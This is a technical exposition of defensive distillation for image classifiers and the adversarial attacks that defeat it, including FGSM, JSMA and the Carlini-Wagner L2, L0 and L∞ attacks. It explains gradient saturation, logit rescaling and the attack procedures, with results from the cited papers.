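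The fast gradient sign method fails when the gradient rounds to zero. Papernot and McDaniel found that, with ε = 0.3, its success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% on the undistilled network to under 1.5% on a network distilled at T = 100. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested networks distilled at T = 50 on MNIST and on notMNIST, a dataset of letters. The images the attack produced were usually identical to the originals because the gradient had rounded to zero.

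The JSMA has this problem at even smaller gaps when it uses the derivatives of the probabilities. Because the probabilities sum to 1, any increase in the target's probability equals the combined decrease in all the others, so β = −α and the score −αβ becomes α². Since α is proportional to the target's probability, α² rounds to zero at about half the usual gap, around 52. At T = 10, an ordinary gap of 5.2 is enough. This may be why the attack's success rate on MNIST had already fallen so far at T = 5 and T = 10.

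### Untargeted and targeted losses

An untargeted attack uses the correct class as the label p in the cross-entropy gradient, Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ∇zᵢ. Saturation brings every factor qᵢ − pᵢ close to zero, so the gradient vanishes. Before it vanishes completely, rounding also distorts its direction. At logit gaps between about 17 and 104, the correct class's factor is exactly zero while those of other classes can remain nonzero, so the gradient still includes directions for raising the other logits but none for lowering the correct one.

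A targeted attack uses the wrong class t as the label. With the same saturated network and correct class y, the factor is −1 for t, 1 for y, and zero for every other class. The gradient is therefore ∇zᵧ − ∇zₜ, which doesn't vanish. It is about T times larger than on an ordinary network because the logits are enlarged.

With only two classes, the correct class y and the other class o, the comparison is especially simple. Let d = ∇zₒ − ∇zᵧ, the direction that most quickly raises the wrong logit relative to the correct one. The two attacks move along

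untargeted: qₒ · d

targeted: qᵧ · d

The directions are identical, and the fast gradient sign method discards the size of the gradient, so its untargeted and targeted versions would produce the same image in exact arithmetic. They differ on a distilled network only because the computer rounds qₒ to zero and qᵧ to one.

Katzir and Elovici saw this difference in their two-digit experiment. At T = 30, the untargeted method failed on most images, while the targeted version fooled the network. They had expected the two to be equivalent, because an image that leaves one class must enter the other. They then proved that, as T grows, the derivative of the untargeted loss with respect to the correct logit approaches 0, while the derivative of the targeted loss with respect to the target logit approaches −1.

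The limits are right, but some conclusions drawn from them go too far. One is that distillation can provide complete protection against untargeted attacks, but an attacker who accepts any wrong class can also use a successful targeted attack. Another is that the targeted derivative of −1 is typically several orders of magnitude larger than without distillation. In the example with logits 10, 5 and 0, that derivative is already −0.993 for the target "3" in the ordinary network. Most of the growth in the pixel gradient comes from the derivatives of the logits, which the limit doesn't include.

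Ross and Doshi-Velez also found that distilled networks had vanishing untargeted gradients and very large targeted ones, and that the targeted attack worked. They suggested that the targeted gradients might be large because ∇log q = ∇q/q, where q is tiny. But ∇q contains a factor of q, which cancels the division. The growth of the logits should make these gradients about 50 times larger at T = 50, but Ross and Doshi-Velez describe the difference as many orders of magnitude, so something else in the training probably contributed.

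Whether a targeted loss works in practice depends on how the program computes it. The reliable way is to compute the logarithm directly from the logits:

log qₜ = zₜ − z_max − log Σₗ exp(zₗ − z_max)

where z_max is the largest logit. For the logits 1000, 500 and 0 and the target "3", this gives −500, so the loss is 500 and its derivatives with respect to the logits are 1, −1 and 0. A program that computes the softmax first gets a probability of exactly zero for "3" and then has to take its logarithm. The result is minus infinity, with no usable derivative. Some programs replace the zero with a small constant, but the derivative of a constant is zero.

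This probably explains why Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS made no progress on distilled networks, even though it uses a targeted loss. They report that the gradient rounded to zero, which is expected if the loss used rounded probabilities. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax restored the gradient.

Katzir and Elovici treated the JSMA as an exception because it is a targeted attack that distillation stops. They attributed this to the part of the attack that lowers the correct class's probability, which they regarded as untargeted. A simpler explanation is that the attack uses derivatives of the probabilities, not of their logarithms. The derivative of the target class's probability qₜ with respect to its logit is qₜ(1 − qₜ), which vanishes along with qₜ. The part of the attack that raises the target class's probability therefore fails too.

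### Multiplying an ordinary network's logits by 100

Multiplying the weights and biases of any trained classifier's final layer by 100 isolates the effect of scale from everything else that distillation does, because it requires no soft labels or further training. Every logit becomes 100 times larger, but their order stays the same for every image, so the classifier makes exactly the same decisions as before.

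Each adversarial example for the original network therefore still works, at the same distance. The robustness ρ(F) that Papernot and colleagues defined depends only on labels and distances, so it can't change either. But the network's confidence rises to nearly 100%, and the derivatives of its probabilities shrink drastically at most images. The untargeted fast gradient sign method often returns images unchanged, and the JSMA fails on most images if it uses probabilities. The network would look far more robust by the measurements in the 2015 paper.

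An estimate based on the logits doesn't have this problem. Let g be the logit gap between the predicted class and another class. A small change r to the image changes the gap by approximately ∇g · r. The shortest change, by L2 length, that closes the gap points directly against ∇g and has the length

estimated distance = g / ‖∇g‖

Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both g and ‖∇g‖ by 100, and the ratio stays the same. For two classes with a gap of 5 and a gradient of length 2.5, the numbers are:

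| Quantity | Ordinary network | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 |
| Length of the gap's gradient | 2.5 | 250 |
| Estimated distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the untargeted loss gradient | 0.017 | 2 × 10⁻²¹⁵ (0 in 32-bit arithmetic) |
| Length of the targeted loss gradient | 2.5 | 250 |

The estimate is only first-order, because real networks are not exactly linear, but the decisions stay exactly the same. DeepFool chooses its steps with the same kind of ratio, so it would take the same steps on both networks if it worked from the logits. Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool fails on distilled networks because the gradient of the probabilities is almost always zero.

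Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested another group's CIFAR-10 defense whose loss gradient was zero at almost every pixel. They divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit. PGD was ineffective on the original network, but rescaling the logits alone made the estimate of the network's robustness much more accurate.

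Other experiments show that the apparent protection doesn't require distillation. Katzir and Elovici trained a single network at a high temperature on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then reset the temperature to 1. They report that these networks were about as accurate and as resistant to attack as distilled ones. This largely answers the question left open by the 2015 success rates: the protection came from the change of temperature and didn't depend on the information in the soft labels.

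Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) give detailed figures for a similar test in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. They trained a standard ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures, without distillation. They then attacked it at temperature 1 with 20 steps of untargeted PGD, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Training temperature | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under untargeted PGD |
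|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% |

The same networks did not resist targeted attacks. Xuan and colleagues argued that attacking at temperature 1 does not shrink the gradients and so reveals the network's true sensitivity. Like the 2015 argument, this mistakenly ignores the growth of the logits during training. They also proposed that high temperatures leave an image about equally similar to all the wrong classes, which gives an untargeted attack no clear direction. That may contribute, but it isn't needed to explain why the gradients are so small.

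Training at a high temperature does more than multiply the logits by a constant. In the table, accuracy on the original images changes slightly with temperature, and Agarwala and colleagues found larger effects on some architectures. A distilled network's boundaries can therefore lie somewhat closer to or farther from the images than an ordinary network's. Measuring the difference requires attacks that work regardless of the scale of the logits.

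Larger logits also do not explain two of Carlini and Wagner's observations. They found that the JSMA fails on distilled networks even when it uses the logits. They argued that the attack gives equal weight to changes in every logit, including those of classes too unlikely to matter, and that larger logits magnify this weakness. But multiplying all the logits by T multiplies both α and β by T, which leaves their signs and the ranking of the pixel pairs unchanged, so the attack would choose the same pixels. Distillation must have changed the relationships among the logits as well as their size. They also reported that dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work on distilled networks, and wrote that they could not explain why.

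## July 2016: the first successful attack and the authors' next report

On July 14, 2016, Carlini and Wagner published a short paper describing a modified JSMA that defeats defensive distillation on MNIST. They retrained the nine-layer digit network with distillation at T = 100, where the defense had looked strongest. The modified attack reached its target class in 96.4% of attempts, compared with 0.45% in the 2015 evaluation. Five days later, Papernot and McDaniel reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

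### Why both versions of the JSMA failed

The 0.45% figure is for the version of the JSMA that takes its derivatives from the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner mentioned this only in a footnote to their July paper. In the main text, they explained why the original version, which uses the logits, fails. In a later revision of their longer paper, they named the logit version JSMA-Z and the probability version JSMA-F, and explained separately why each fails.

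JSMA-F fails because of saturation, which leaves it with almost no nonzero derivatives to rank.

JSMA-Z bypasses the softmax and has large derivatives, but it counts a change in any logit as equally important. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, and leaves the others unchanged. Then α = 10 and β = 15. The attack selects only pairs of pixels whose total β is negative, so it rejects this pixel unless its partner's β is below −15. But if the least likely class's logit is 100 below the largest, raising it by 15 makes no practical difference to the output. The derivative of the target's probability reflects this because it weights the change in each logit by that class's probability. Here that derivative is positive, so the pixel is a good choice.

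Carlini and Wagner were surprised that JSMA-Z works even on undistilled networks. In their tests on undistilled networks, with no limit on the number of changes, both JSMA-Z and JSMA-F always reached a randomly chosen target. JSMA-F needed fewer changes on average than JSMA-Z on MNIST (45 compared with 56) but more on CIFAR-10 (110 compared with 58), so giving every logit equal weight, as JSMA-Z does, is not always a handicap.

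Carlini and Wagner argued that the larger logits of a distilled network make the problem much worse. But larger logits alone would not change which pixels the attack picks, and they did not measure what else distillation does to the logits. The July paper also gives no separate success rate for JSMA-Z on the distilled network.

### The repair

The modified attack uses the probabilities, but computes them after dividing the logits by the training temperature:

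q̂ = softmax(z/T)

Dividing the logits by T reverses their enlargement. At T = 100, for example, logits of 1000, 500 and 0 become 10, 5 and 0, and the derivatives are usable again.

The attacker makes this change only in a private copy of the network. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, so the copy gives every image the same label as the network in use. The attacker doesn't need the exact value of T, since any divisor that brings the logits back to an ordinary size restores the gradients.

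Carlini and Wagner also replaced the product −αβ with the difference α − β, which they found slightly more successful, and searched single pixels instead of pairs. The new rule picks the pixel p with the largest value of

2 · ∂q̂ₜ/∂xₚ − Σⱼ ∂q̂ⱼ/∂xₚ

where the sum runs over all the classes, including the target. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, their derivatives add up to 0, and the sum disappears. The rule simply chooses the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

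The same fact explains why these two changes matter much less than the division. With probabilities, β = −α, so the old product is α² and the new difference is 2α. Both rank pixels with a positive α in the same order, though the product rounds to zero sooner. Considering pairs adds nothing, because the α of a pair is the sum of its two pixels' values, so the best pair is the two best single pixels.

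Searching single pixels saves a great deal of work. A digit image has 784 pixels but 306,936 possible pairs, about 390 times as many. (The paper gives the saving as 768-fold and also takes 768 as the number of pixels in an image.)

### Results on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner kept the 2015 evaluation's limit of 112 changed pixels and ran the modified attack on an undistilled network as a baseline.

| Network | Attack | Targeted success | Average pixels changed |
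|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, T = 100 | JSMA-F, 2015 evaluation | 0.45% | not comparable |
| Distilled, T = 100 | Modified JSMA | 96.4% | 36.4 |
| Undistilled | JSMA-F, 2015 evaluation | 95.89% | not comparable |
| Undistilled | Modified JSMA | 86% | 45 |

They also checked that the attack works at other training temperatures between 1 and 100.

Carlini and Wagner concluded only that distillation gave no additional security, although the two results for the modified attack, taken at face value, suggest that it made the network easier to fool. They called that comparison not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. The best results on each network, 96.4% with distillation and 95.89% without, support their conclusion, although the networks were trained separately.

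The pixel counts are harder to interpret because they depend on how the average treats failed attempts. If each failure counts as 112 pixels, which is how the original JSMA paper handled its own limit, the successful attempts averaged about 34 pixels on both networks. If the averages cover only successes, the attack changed fewer pixels on the distilled network.

The experiment covers one dataset, one architecture and one measure of distortion, L0. It leaves open whether the defense helps on CIFAR-10 or against attacks that make small changes across the whole image. But the 2015 paper's strongest result was for this dataset and this distortion measure, and here the July paper's evidence against the defense is decisive, because each successful attempt produces an actual adversarial example within the distortion limit. The attack is a greedy search, so it doesn't establish how close the nearest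 adversarial example is.

Carlini and Wagner advised anyone who proposes a defense to find out why existing attacks fail on it and to look for an argument that nobody can adapt those attacks to defeat it. The 2015 paper had made such an argument, but dividing by T refuted it.

### The report of July 19

Papernot and McDaniel also tested the defense against the fast gradient sign method. They trained the same digit network without distillation and then with it at several temperatures from 1 to 100, and made one adversarial example for each of the 10,000 test images. They reported a drop in the attack's success rate from 88.03% to under 1.5% at ε = 0.3, and concluded that distillation mitigates this attack as well as the JSMA. Their report repeats the 0.45% figure for the JSMA and doesn't mention Carlini and Wagner's result.

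The remaining successes may be images that the network would have misclassified without an attack. Carlini and Wagner's network distilled at T = 100 misclassified 0.9% of unaltered test images. If Papernot and McDaniel counted every misclassified image as a success, a success rate below 1.5% is close to what an attack would score by returning every image unchanged. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the attack usually did return images unchanged on MNIST.

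### What a one-step attack can show

Each success of a one-step attack is an actual adversarial example, so 88.03% is a rough lower bound on the share of test images that could be pushed into a wrong class by changing no pixel by more than 0.3.

A failed attack proves very little about a network's robustness. Moving each of 784 pixels up or down by ε can produce about 10²³⁶ different images, and the attack tests only one of them, or none if the gradient has rounded to zero. A lower success rate on one network than on another shows greater robustness only if the attack is about equally good at finding adversarial examples on both, and saturation makes it far worse on the distilled network.

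Label smoothing, which the 2015 paper had tested against the JSMA, is an example. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), a survey by Papernot and colleagues, describes it as improving robustness to the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, but not to the JSMA, which is more precise and takes more computation. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found an extreme case on MNIST: a small network trained with label smoothing kept 99.03% accuracy under the one-step attack, while the same network trained without it fell to 0%.

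On CIFAR-10, they compared label smoothing with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples. They used the one-step attack and ODI, a much stronger attack that takes 20 steps from each of 20 starting points chosen to produce varied logits. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, ODI |
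|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 94.74% | 67.17% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training | 86.83% | 56.88% | 49.13% |

Label smoothing was the better defense against the one-step attack, but the stronger attack reversed the ranking and left the label-smoothed model with almost no correct answers.

### An unexplained result

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner could not explain why dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work. If the logits had grown exactly in proportion to T, the division would have produced an ordinary network, on which the attack succeeds most of the time.

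The result is even stranger because the same division made the L-BFGS attack work again. The gradients of the rescaled loss must therefore help an optimizer that takes many steps, but apparently not an attack that takes only one.

The test itself may explain some of the mystery. Carlini and Wagner don't give its success rate, dataset or value of ε. Elsewhere in the paper they use a targeted form of the attack, which is weak even without a defense. On the undistilled digit network, it reached a random target for only 42% of images at any ε, and it never reached the hardest target. If they used the same form here, a low success rate would be less surprising. Papernot and McDaniel's report can't settle the matter because they don't specify the temperature at which they computed the gradients.

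No later paper seems to have explained the result. The closest attempts, by Katzir and Elovici and by Ross and Doshi-Velez, deal with undivided logits. Both pairs fooled distilled networks with a single targeted step, so these networks have no general resistance to one-step attacks. Untargeted steps failed in their experiments because of vanishing gradients, but that can't explain a failure that persists after the division has restored the gradients.

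*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) suggested that distillation reduces the gradients near the training images. This explanation has the same limitation, because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

An explanation has to involve the gradient's direction. One possible explanation, proposed by Xuan and colleagues, is that high temperatures leave an untargeted attack without a clear direction. In classifiers trained at high temperatures, they measured how far each image's internal features were from the last layer's weights for each wrong class. These distances became more alike as the temperature rose, up to a point. Dividing the logits would add to the effect because it also makes the softmax treat the wrong classes more evenly. However, Xuan and colleagues didn't use distillation or divide the logits in their attacks, and their explanation wouldn't apply if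 Carlini and Wagner's test was targeted.

Alternatively, the loss may curve so sharply near the image that the gradient there poorly predicts the loss a distance of ε away. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) documented this in adversarially trained networks on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One-step attacks failed to produce adversarial examples for those networks, although such examples existed in other directions. Similar curvature in distilled networks would explain why L-BFGS, which recomputes the gradient as it moves, succeeded with the rescaled loss when a single step did not. Testing this would require plotting the rescaled loss around individual images, which none of these papers did for a distilled network.

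## August 2016: the Carlini-Wagner attacks, step by step

A month after defeating the defense with a modified JSMA, Carlini and Wagner posted a longer paper and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. It introduces three attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞ distortion. All three work directly on the logits, so the attacker doesn't need to know the training temperature or divide by it.

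### Replacing the label with a loss

Carlini and Wagner started from the same problem as the L-BFGS attack: finding the smallest change δ that gives an image x the label t. They replaced the condition on the label with a function f that is at most zero exactly when the network assigns the label t, and added that function to the chosen distance D:

minimize D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1]

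The constant c weights the loss. A larger c makes the attack more likely to reach its target but leaves the image further from the original. In L-BFGS, c weighted the distance instead, so increasing it had the opposite effect.

Many functions meet the condition on f, and several of Carlini and Wagner's candidates reach zero when the target class wins and stay there instead of going negative. Only the distance term then has a slope, so the optimizer moves the image back toward the original until it is about to lose the target label. Cross-entropy doesn't flatten at the boundary, so the attack can keep lowering it by moving the image further away after it has already succeeded.

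### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST instances with an undistilled network. For each loss, they tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 optimization steps at each value. The table shows their results for a random wrong class and for whichever wrong class was hardest to reach. In the table, q stands for probabilities, z for logits, and m for the highest-scoring class other than t. Softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(a, 0).

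| Loss | Formula | Distortion, random target | Success, random target | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log qₜ plus a constant | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability difference | max(qₘ − qₜ, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| Smoothed probability difference | softplus(qₘ − qₜ) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| Probability below one half | max(0.5 − qₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
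| Log-probability | −log(2qₜ) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| Logit difference | max(zₘ − zₜ, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothed logit difference | softplus(zₘ − zₜ) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

The distortions are averages over successful attempts only. The probability difference has the lowest average, 3.22, because it failed on the harder 56% of attempts. Carlini and Wagner built their attacks on the logit difference, which needed the smallest changes among the losses that always succeeded. The distortions are probably squared distances, since the finished L2 attack averages 1.76 on MNIST in the paper's main evaluation, and 1.76² is about 3.1.

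Two formulas in the table are corrections. The revised paper prints the log-probability loss as −log(2qₜ − 2), which is the logarithm of a negative number whenever qₜ is below 1. The paper's first version, which formulated the attack as untargeted, has −log(2 − 2q_y), where y is the correct class. The targeted counterpart is −log(2qₜ), which is zero when the target's probability is one half.

The revised paper also prints the cross-entropy loss with a minus sign that seems to be left over from the untargeted version. Minimizing the loss as printed would make the target less likely. With the sign corrected, it differs from −log(2qₜ) only by a constant, so the two losses have the same gradient and should have produced the same images. Their distortions were 4.35 and 3.58, so the code for at least one must have differed from these formulas. This makes those two rows hard to compare, but it doesn't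 affect the low success rates of the three losses on plain probabilities.

Those three losses did better with another way of keeping pixels in range, but still succeeded on only 63% to 74% of random targets. In the first version's untargeted test, which is easier, they succeeded 53% to 79% of the time. All these tests used an ordinary network, without the larger logits that distillation produces. Success rates also fell as the target became harder, as expected if the failures come from a target probability that starts too close to zero.

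### Why the logit difference survives saturation

While the target is still losing, the gradient of the logit-difference loss is

∇f = ∇zₘ − ∇zₜ

It contains no exponentials and no probabilities. If distillation has enlarged the logits in full proportion to T, so that z = Tu for ordinary logits u, the gradient becomes

∇f = T · (∇uₘ − ∇uₜ)

The gradient has the same direction as on the ordinary network and is T times longer. Saturation of the softmax doesn't affect it, because the loss doesn't use the softmax.

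For the probability difference with two classes, differentiating the softmax gives

∇(qₘ − qₜ) = 2·qₘ·qₜ · (∇zₘ − ∇zₜ)

This is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 2·qₘ·qₜ, so the gradient of the probability loss points in the right direction. On a saturated network, however, 2·qₘ·qₜ is almost zero, which makes the gradient almost zero too.

Taking a logarithm removes the problem, which is why the log-probability loss also succeeded every time. On a saturated network, −log qₜ computed directly from the logits is almost exactly the largest logit minus zₜ, so its gradient is nearly the same as that of the logit difference. The logit difference is safer in practice because it doesn't use a probability, which a program might round to zero before taking the logarithm.

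The attacker loses that advantage by supplying probabilities instead of logits, and the published code guards against this mistake. The instructions in Carlini's *nn robust attacks* (2016) require the network to return its output without the softmax. The L0 program, Carlini's *l0_attack.py* (2016), stops with an error if the outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

### One step on a saturated classifier

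In the three-class digit classifier, the logits for "2", "3" and "7" are 10, 5 and 0, and the attacker wants "3". Two pixels, a and b, are both mid-gray (0.5). Brightening a changes the three logits at rates of −4, 6 and 0, and brightening b changes them at rates of 3, −2 and 0. The attacker should therefore brighten a and darken b.

Now multiply all the logits by 100, as full enlargement at T = 100 would. The logits are 1000, 500 and 0, and the rates are also 100 times larger. In 32-bit arithmetic the probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0. The derivatives of three losses for the target "3" are:

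| Loss and pixel | Logits 10, 5, 0 | Logits 1000, 500, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability difference, a | −0.133 | 0 (exactly: −1.4 × 10⁻²¹⁴) |
| Probability difference, b | 0.067 | 0 (exactly: 7 × 10⁻²¹⁵) |
| Log-probability from logits, a | −9.93 | −1000 |
| Log-probability from logits, b | 4.97 | 500 |
| Logit difference, a | −10 | −1000 |
| Logit difference, b | 5 | 500 |

Suppose the attacker moves each pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its derivative. If the attacker uses the logit difference, a rises to 0.505 and b falls to 0.495. On the ordinary network, this reduces the lead of "2" over "3" by 10 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075, from 5 to 4.925. On the enlarged network, the lead falls from 500 to 492.5, which is also a 1.5% reduction. If the attacker uses the probability difference instead, the step is the same on the ordinary network, but the pixels don't move on the enlarged one because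 both derivatives are computed as zero.

### Choosing the weight c

The size of the gradient still matters because the optimizer balances the loss against the distance. If the loss is 100 times steeper and c stays the same, the loss has 100 times too much influence, and the distance the image has moved has little effect on the optimization.

For the logit difference, changing c corrects this exactly. Since max(Ta, 0) = T·max(a, 0) for any positive T,

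D + c·max(Tuₘ − Tuₜ, 0) = D + (cT)·max(uₘ − uₜ, 0)

An attack that uses weight c/T on the enlarged network therefore minimizes the same function as one that uses weight c on the ordinary network. In the example, c = 0.01 on the enlarged network and c = 1 on the ordinary one give identical objectives, so the optimizer takes identical steps.

The attacker searches for c on every image rather than calculating c/T. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that reaches the target is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases, its distortion was within 5% of the distortion from the best c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. On MNIST, the logit-difference attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger distortions.

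The search in Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016) starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. If an image needs c = 0.3 on an ordinary network, the program tries 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and then 0.55. With logits 100 times larger, the same image needs c = 0.003, and the program reaches the right scale without any adjustment, trying 0.001, 0.01 and then 0.0055.

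Skipping this search can give misleading results. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, describes the attack as powerful but slow and notes that fixing c makes it faster. But a value chosen on ordinary networks would be about 100 times too large for a network whose logits are 100 times larger, and would make its adversarial examples look further away than they are.

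No single c works well for a loss whose gradient changes greatly during the attack. Carlini and Wagner argued that cross-entropy has this problem. Moving the image a short distance ε adds ε to the distance term and lowers the weighted loss by about c·|∇f|·ε, so the move reduces the total only if c is greater than 1/|∇f|. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The attack therefore needs a c of about a million to start moving. Near the boundary, a c of about 2 would be enough, and the much larger weight makes the attack keep lowering the loss even when this adds a lot of distance.

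These figures fit the cross-entropy on the correct class, whose gradient is tiny while the network is confident, but not the cross-entropy on the target class, whose gradient is large from the start. The argument is sound for untargeted cross-entropy and for losses on plain probabilities. For the loss max(0.5 − qₜ, 0), the search found an average c of 10⁶.

On a distilled network with a logit gap of 500, c would have to exceed 10²⁰⁰. Even that wouldn't help in 32-bit arithmetic, because the gradient that c multiplies is zero.

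### Keeping the pixels in range

Adversarial images must have pixel values between 0 and 1, but an ordinary optimizer can step outside that range. A version of L-BFGS handles such limits, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to be able to use other optimizers, so they compared three ways to keep pixel values in range.

Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips any pixel that has left the allowed range. This can work poorly with optimizers that use earlier steps to compute the next one, because their updates don't account for the clipping. Clipped gradient descent lets the stored values leave the range and clips them only inside the loss. The derivative for a value far past 1 is then zero, so the optimizer has no gradient to bring it back into range.

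The third method replaces each pixel x′ᵢ with a function of a new variable wᵢ:

x′ᵢ = ½·(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and the attacker can give w any value without producing an invalid image. For the logit difference and random targets, the average distortion was 3.47 with this change of variables, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping. Carlini and Wagner used the change of variables, although projection performed almost the same.

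The change of variables from x′ to w has flat regions of its own. The derivative of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is one half for a mid-gray pixel but approaches zero near black and white. A pixel of exactly 0 would require wᵢ to be minus infinity, so the program first narrows the range of pixel values slightly. A black pixel then starts at about wᵢ = −7.6, where the derivative is only 5 × 10⁻⁷.

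The optimizer, Adam, helps with such small derivatives. It keeps a running average of each variable's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As long as a variable's gradient keeps the same sign and isn't extremely small, the variable moves by about the learning rate at each step, here 0.01. A black pixel can become visibly brighter after several hundred steps, even if its initial derivatives were tiny.

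The attack still needs the search over c with Adam, because Adam rescales the combined gradient of the distance and the loss, and the balance between them depends on c. Carlini and Wagner also tried standard gradient descent, with and without momentum. All three optimizers found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. After 1,000 steps, it was within 5% of the best result in 92% of cases.

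### The complete L2 attack

The finished loss has one more parameter, the confidence κ:

f(x′) = max(zₘ − zₜ, −κ)

With κ = 0, the loss stops falling when the target class's logit equals the largest of the other logits. With κ = 10, it keeps falling until the target's logit leads by 10, which makes the target about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable class. A larger κ produces images that are further from the original but more likely to fool a second network, so attackers use it for transfer attacks. Because κ is a difference between logits, its effect depends on their scale. If a network's logits are enlarged 100 times, a lead of 10 corresponds to a lead of 0.1 on an ordinary network.

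The L2 attack chooses w to

minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where x′ = ½·(tanh(w) + 1)

With the default settings in Carlini's program, it proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the original image to w and set c to 0.001.
2. Starting from the original image, take 10,000 Adam steps on the objective.
3. After each step, check whether the network assigns the target label with the required lead. If it does, and the image is closer to the original than any earlier success, save it.
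4. Raise or lower c according to whether the run succeeded, reset Adam, and return to step 2. The program tries nine values of c in all.
5. Return the closest image saved in any run.

An untargeted version replaces the loss with max(z_y − zₘ, −κ), where y is the correct class and m is its strongest rival.

Gradient descent can settle on an adversarial example that isn't the closest. The paper's version of the attack therefore allows restarts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original to the closest adversarial example found so far. Carlini's program instead starts every run from the original image.

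Stored images also have only 256 brightness levels per pixel, while the optimizer treats brightness as continuous. Carlini and Wagner ignored this during the optimization and rounded the result. Where rounding made the attack worse, they searched greedily among nearby images with whole-number pixel values. Rounding has a negligible effect for most digits but can matter when the attack changes each pixel by only about one level.

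### The L0 attack: removing pixels

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, since a pixel counts the same whether it changes slightly or completely. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels.

The L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change. It runs the L2 attack to find a change δ that makes the network output the target class, then computes the gradient g of the loss at the resulting image. For each pixel, the product gᵢ·δᵢ estimates how much changing that pixel lowered the loss. The L0 attack resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freezes it, and repeats the process on the remaining pixels. When the L2 attack can no longer reach the target class, the L0 attack returns the last successful image.

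The paper writes the rule as choosing the pixel with the smallest gᵢ·δᵢ. Taken literally, this would freeze the most useful pixel, because gᵢ·δᵢ is negative when the change lowers the loss. Carlini's program uses absolute values, which matches the stated purpose. Choosing the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, is simpler but raised the number of changed pixels by a factor of 1.5.

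Each run starts with a very small c and doubles it until the attack succeeds or c passes a limit. It also starts from the previous run's solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the answer very little. To save more time, the program freezes several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number still changed, or six when 400 pixels are still changed.

The JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding pixels and never revising them. The new attack can adjust every remaining pixel after each removal, so a poor early choice does less damage. It is still greedy because it never unfreezes a pixel, and the number of pixels it changes is only an upper bound on the smallest number possible.

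### The L∞ attack: lowering a threshold

The largest single change does have a gradient, but it is unhelpful because it depends on only one pixel. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but does not affect the second, which the loss may meanwhile increase to 0.51. On the next step the two pixels switch roles. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent oscillated like this and made hardly any progress.

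Their solution penalizes every change above a threshold τ:

minimize c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The formula printed in the paper omits the absolute value around δᵢ, so it would not penalize large reductions in brightness. With τ = 0.3, changes of 0.50 and 0.49 add penalties of 0.20 and 0.19, so the optimizer reduces both at once. Changes below 0.3 add no penalty.

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that image. It stops when it can't meet the current threshold. Reaching 0.16, the average L∞ distortion on the undistilled digit network, takes about 17 reductions. As in the L0 attack, c starts very small and doubles after each failure.

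### Performance on undistilled networks

Carlini and Wagner compared their new attacks with earlier ones on undefended networks to find out whether the new attacks were better in general. They used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, and every attack in the table succeeded on all of these images. The iterative gradient sign method repeats small FGSM steps instead of taking one large step.

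| Distance and target | Dataset | New attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest class | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| L2, easiest class | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
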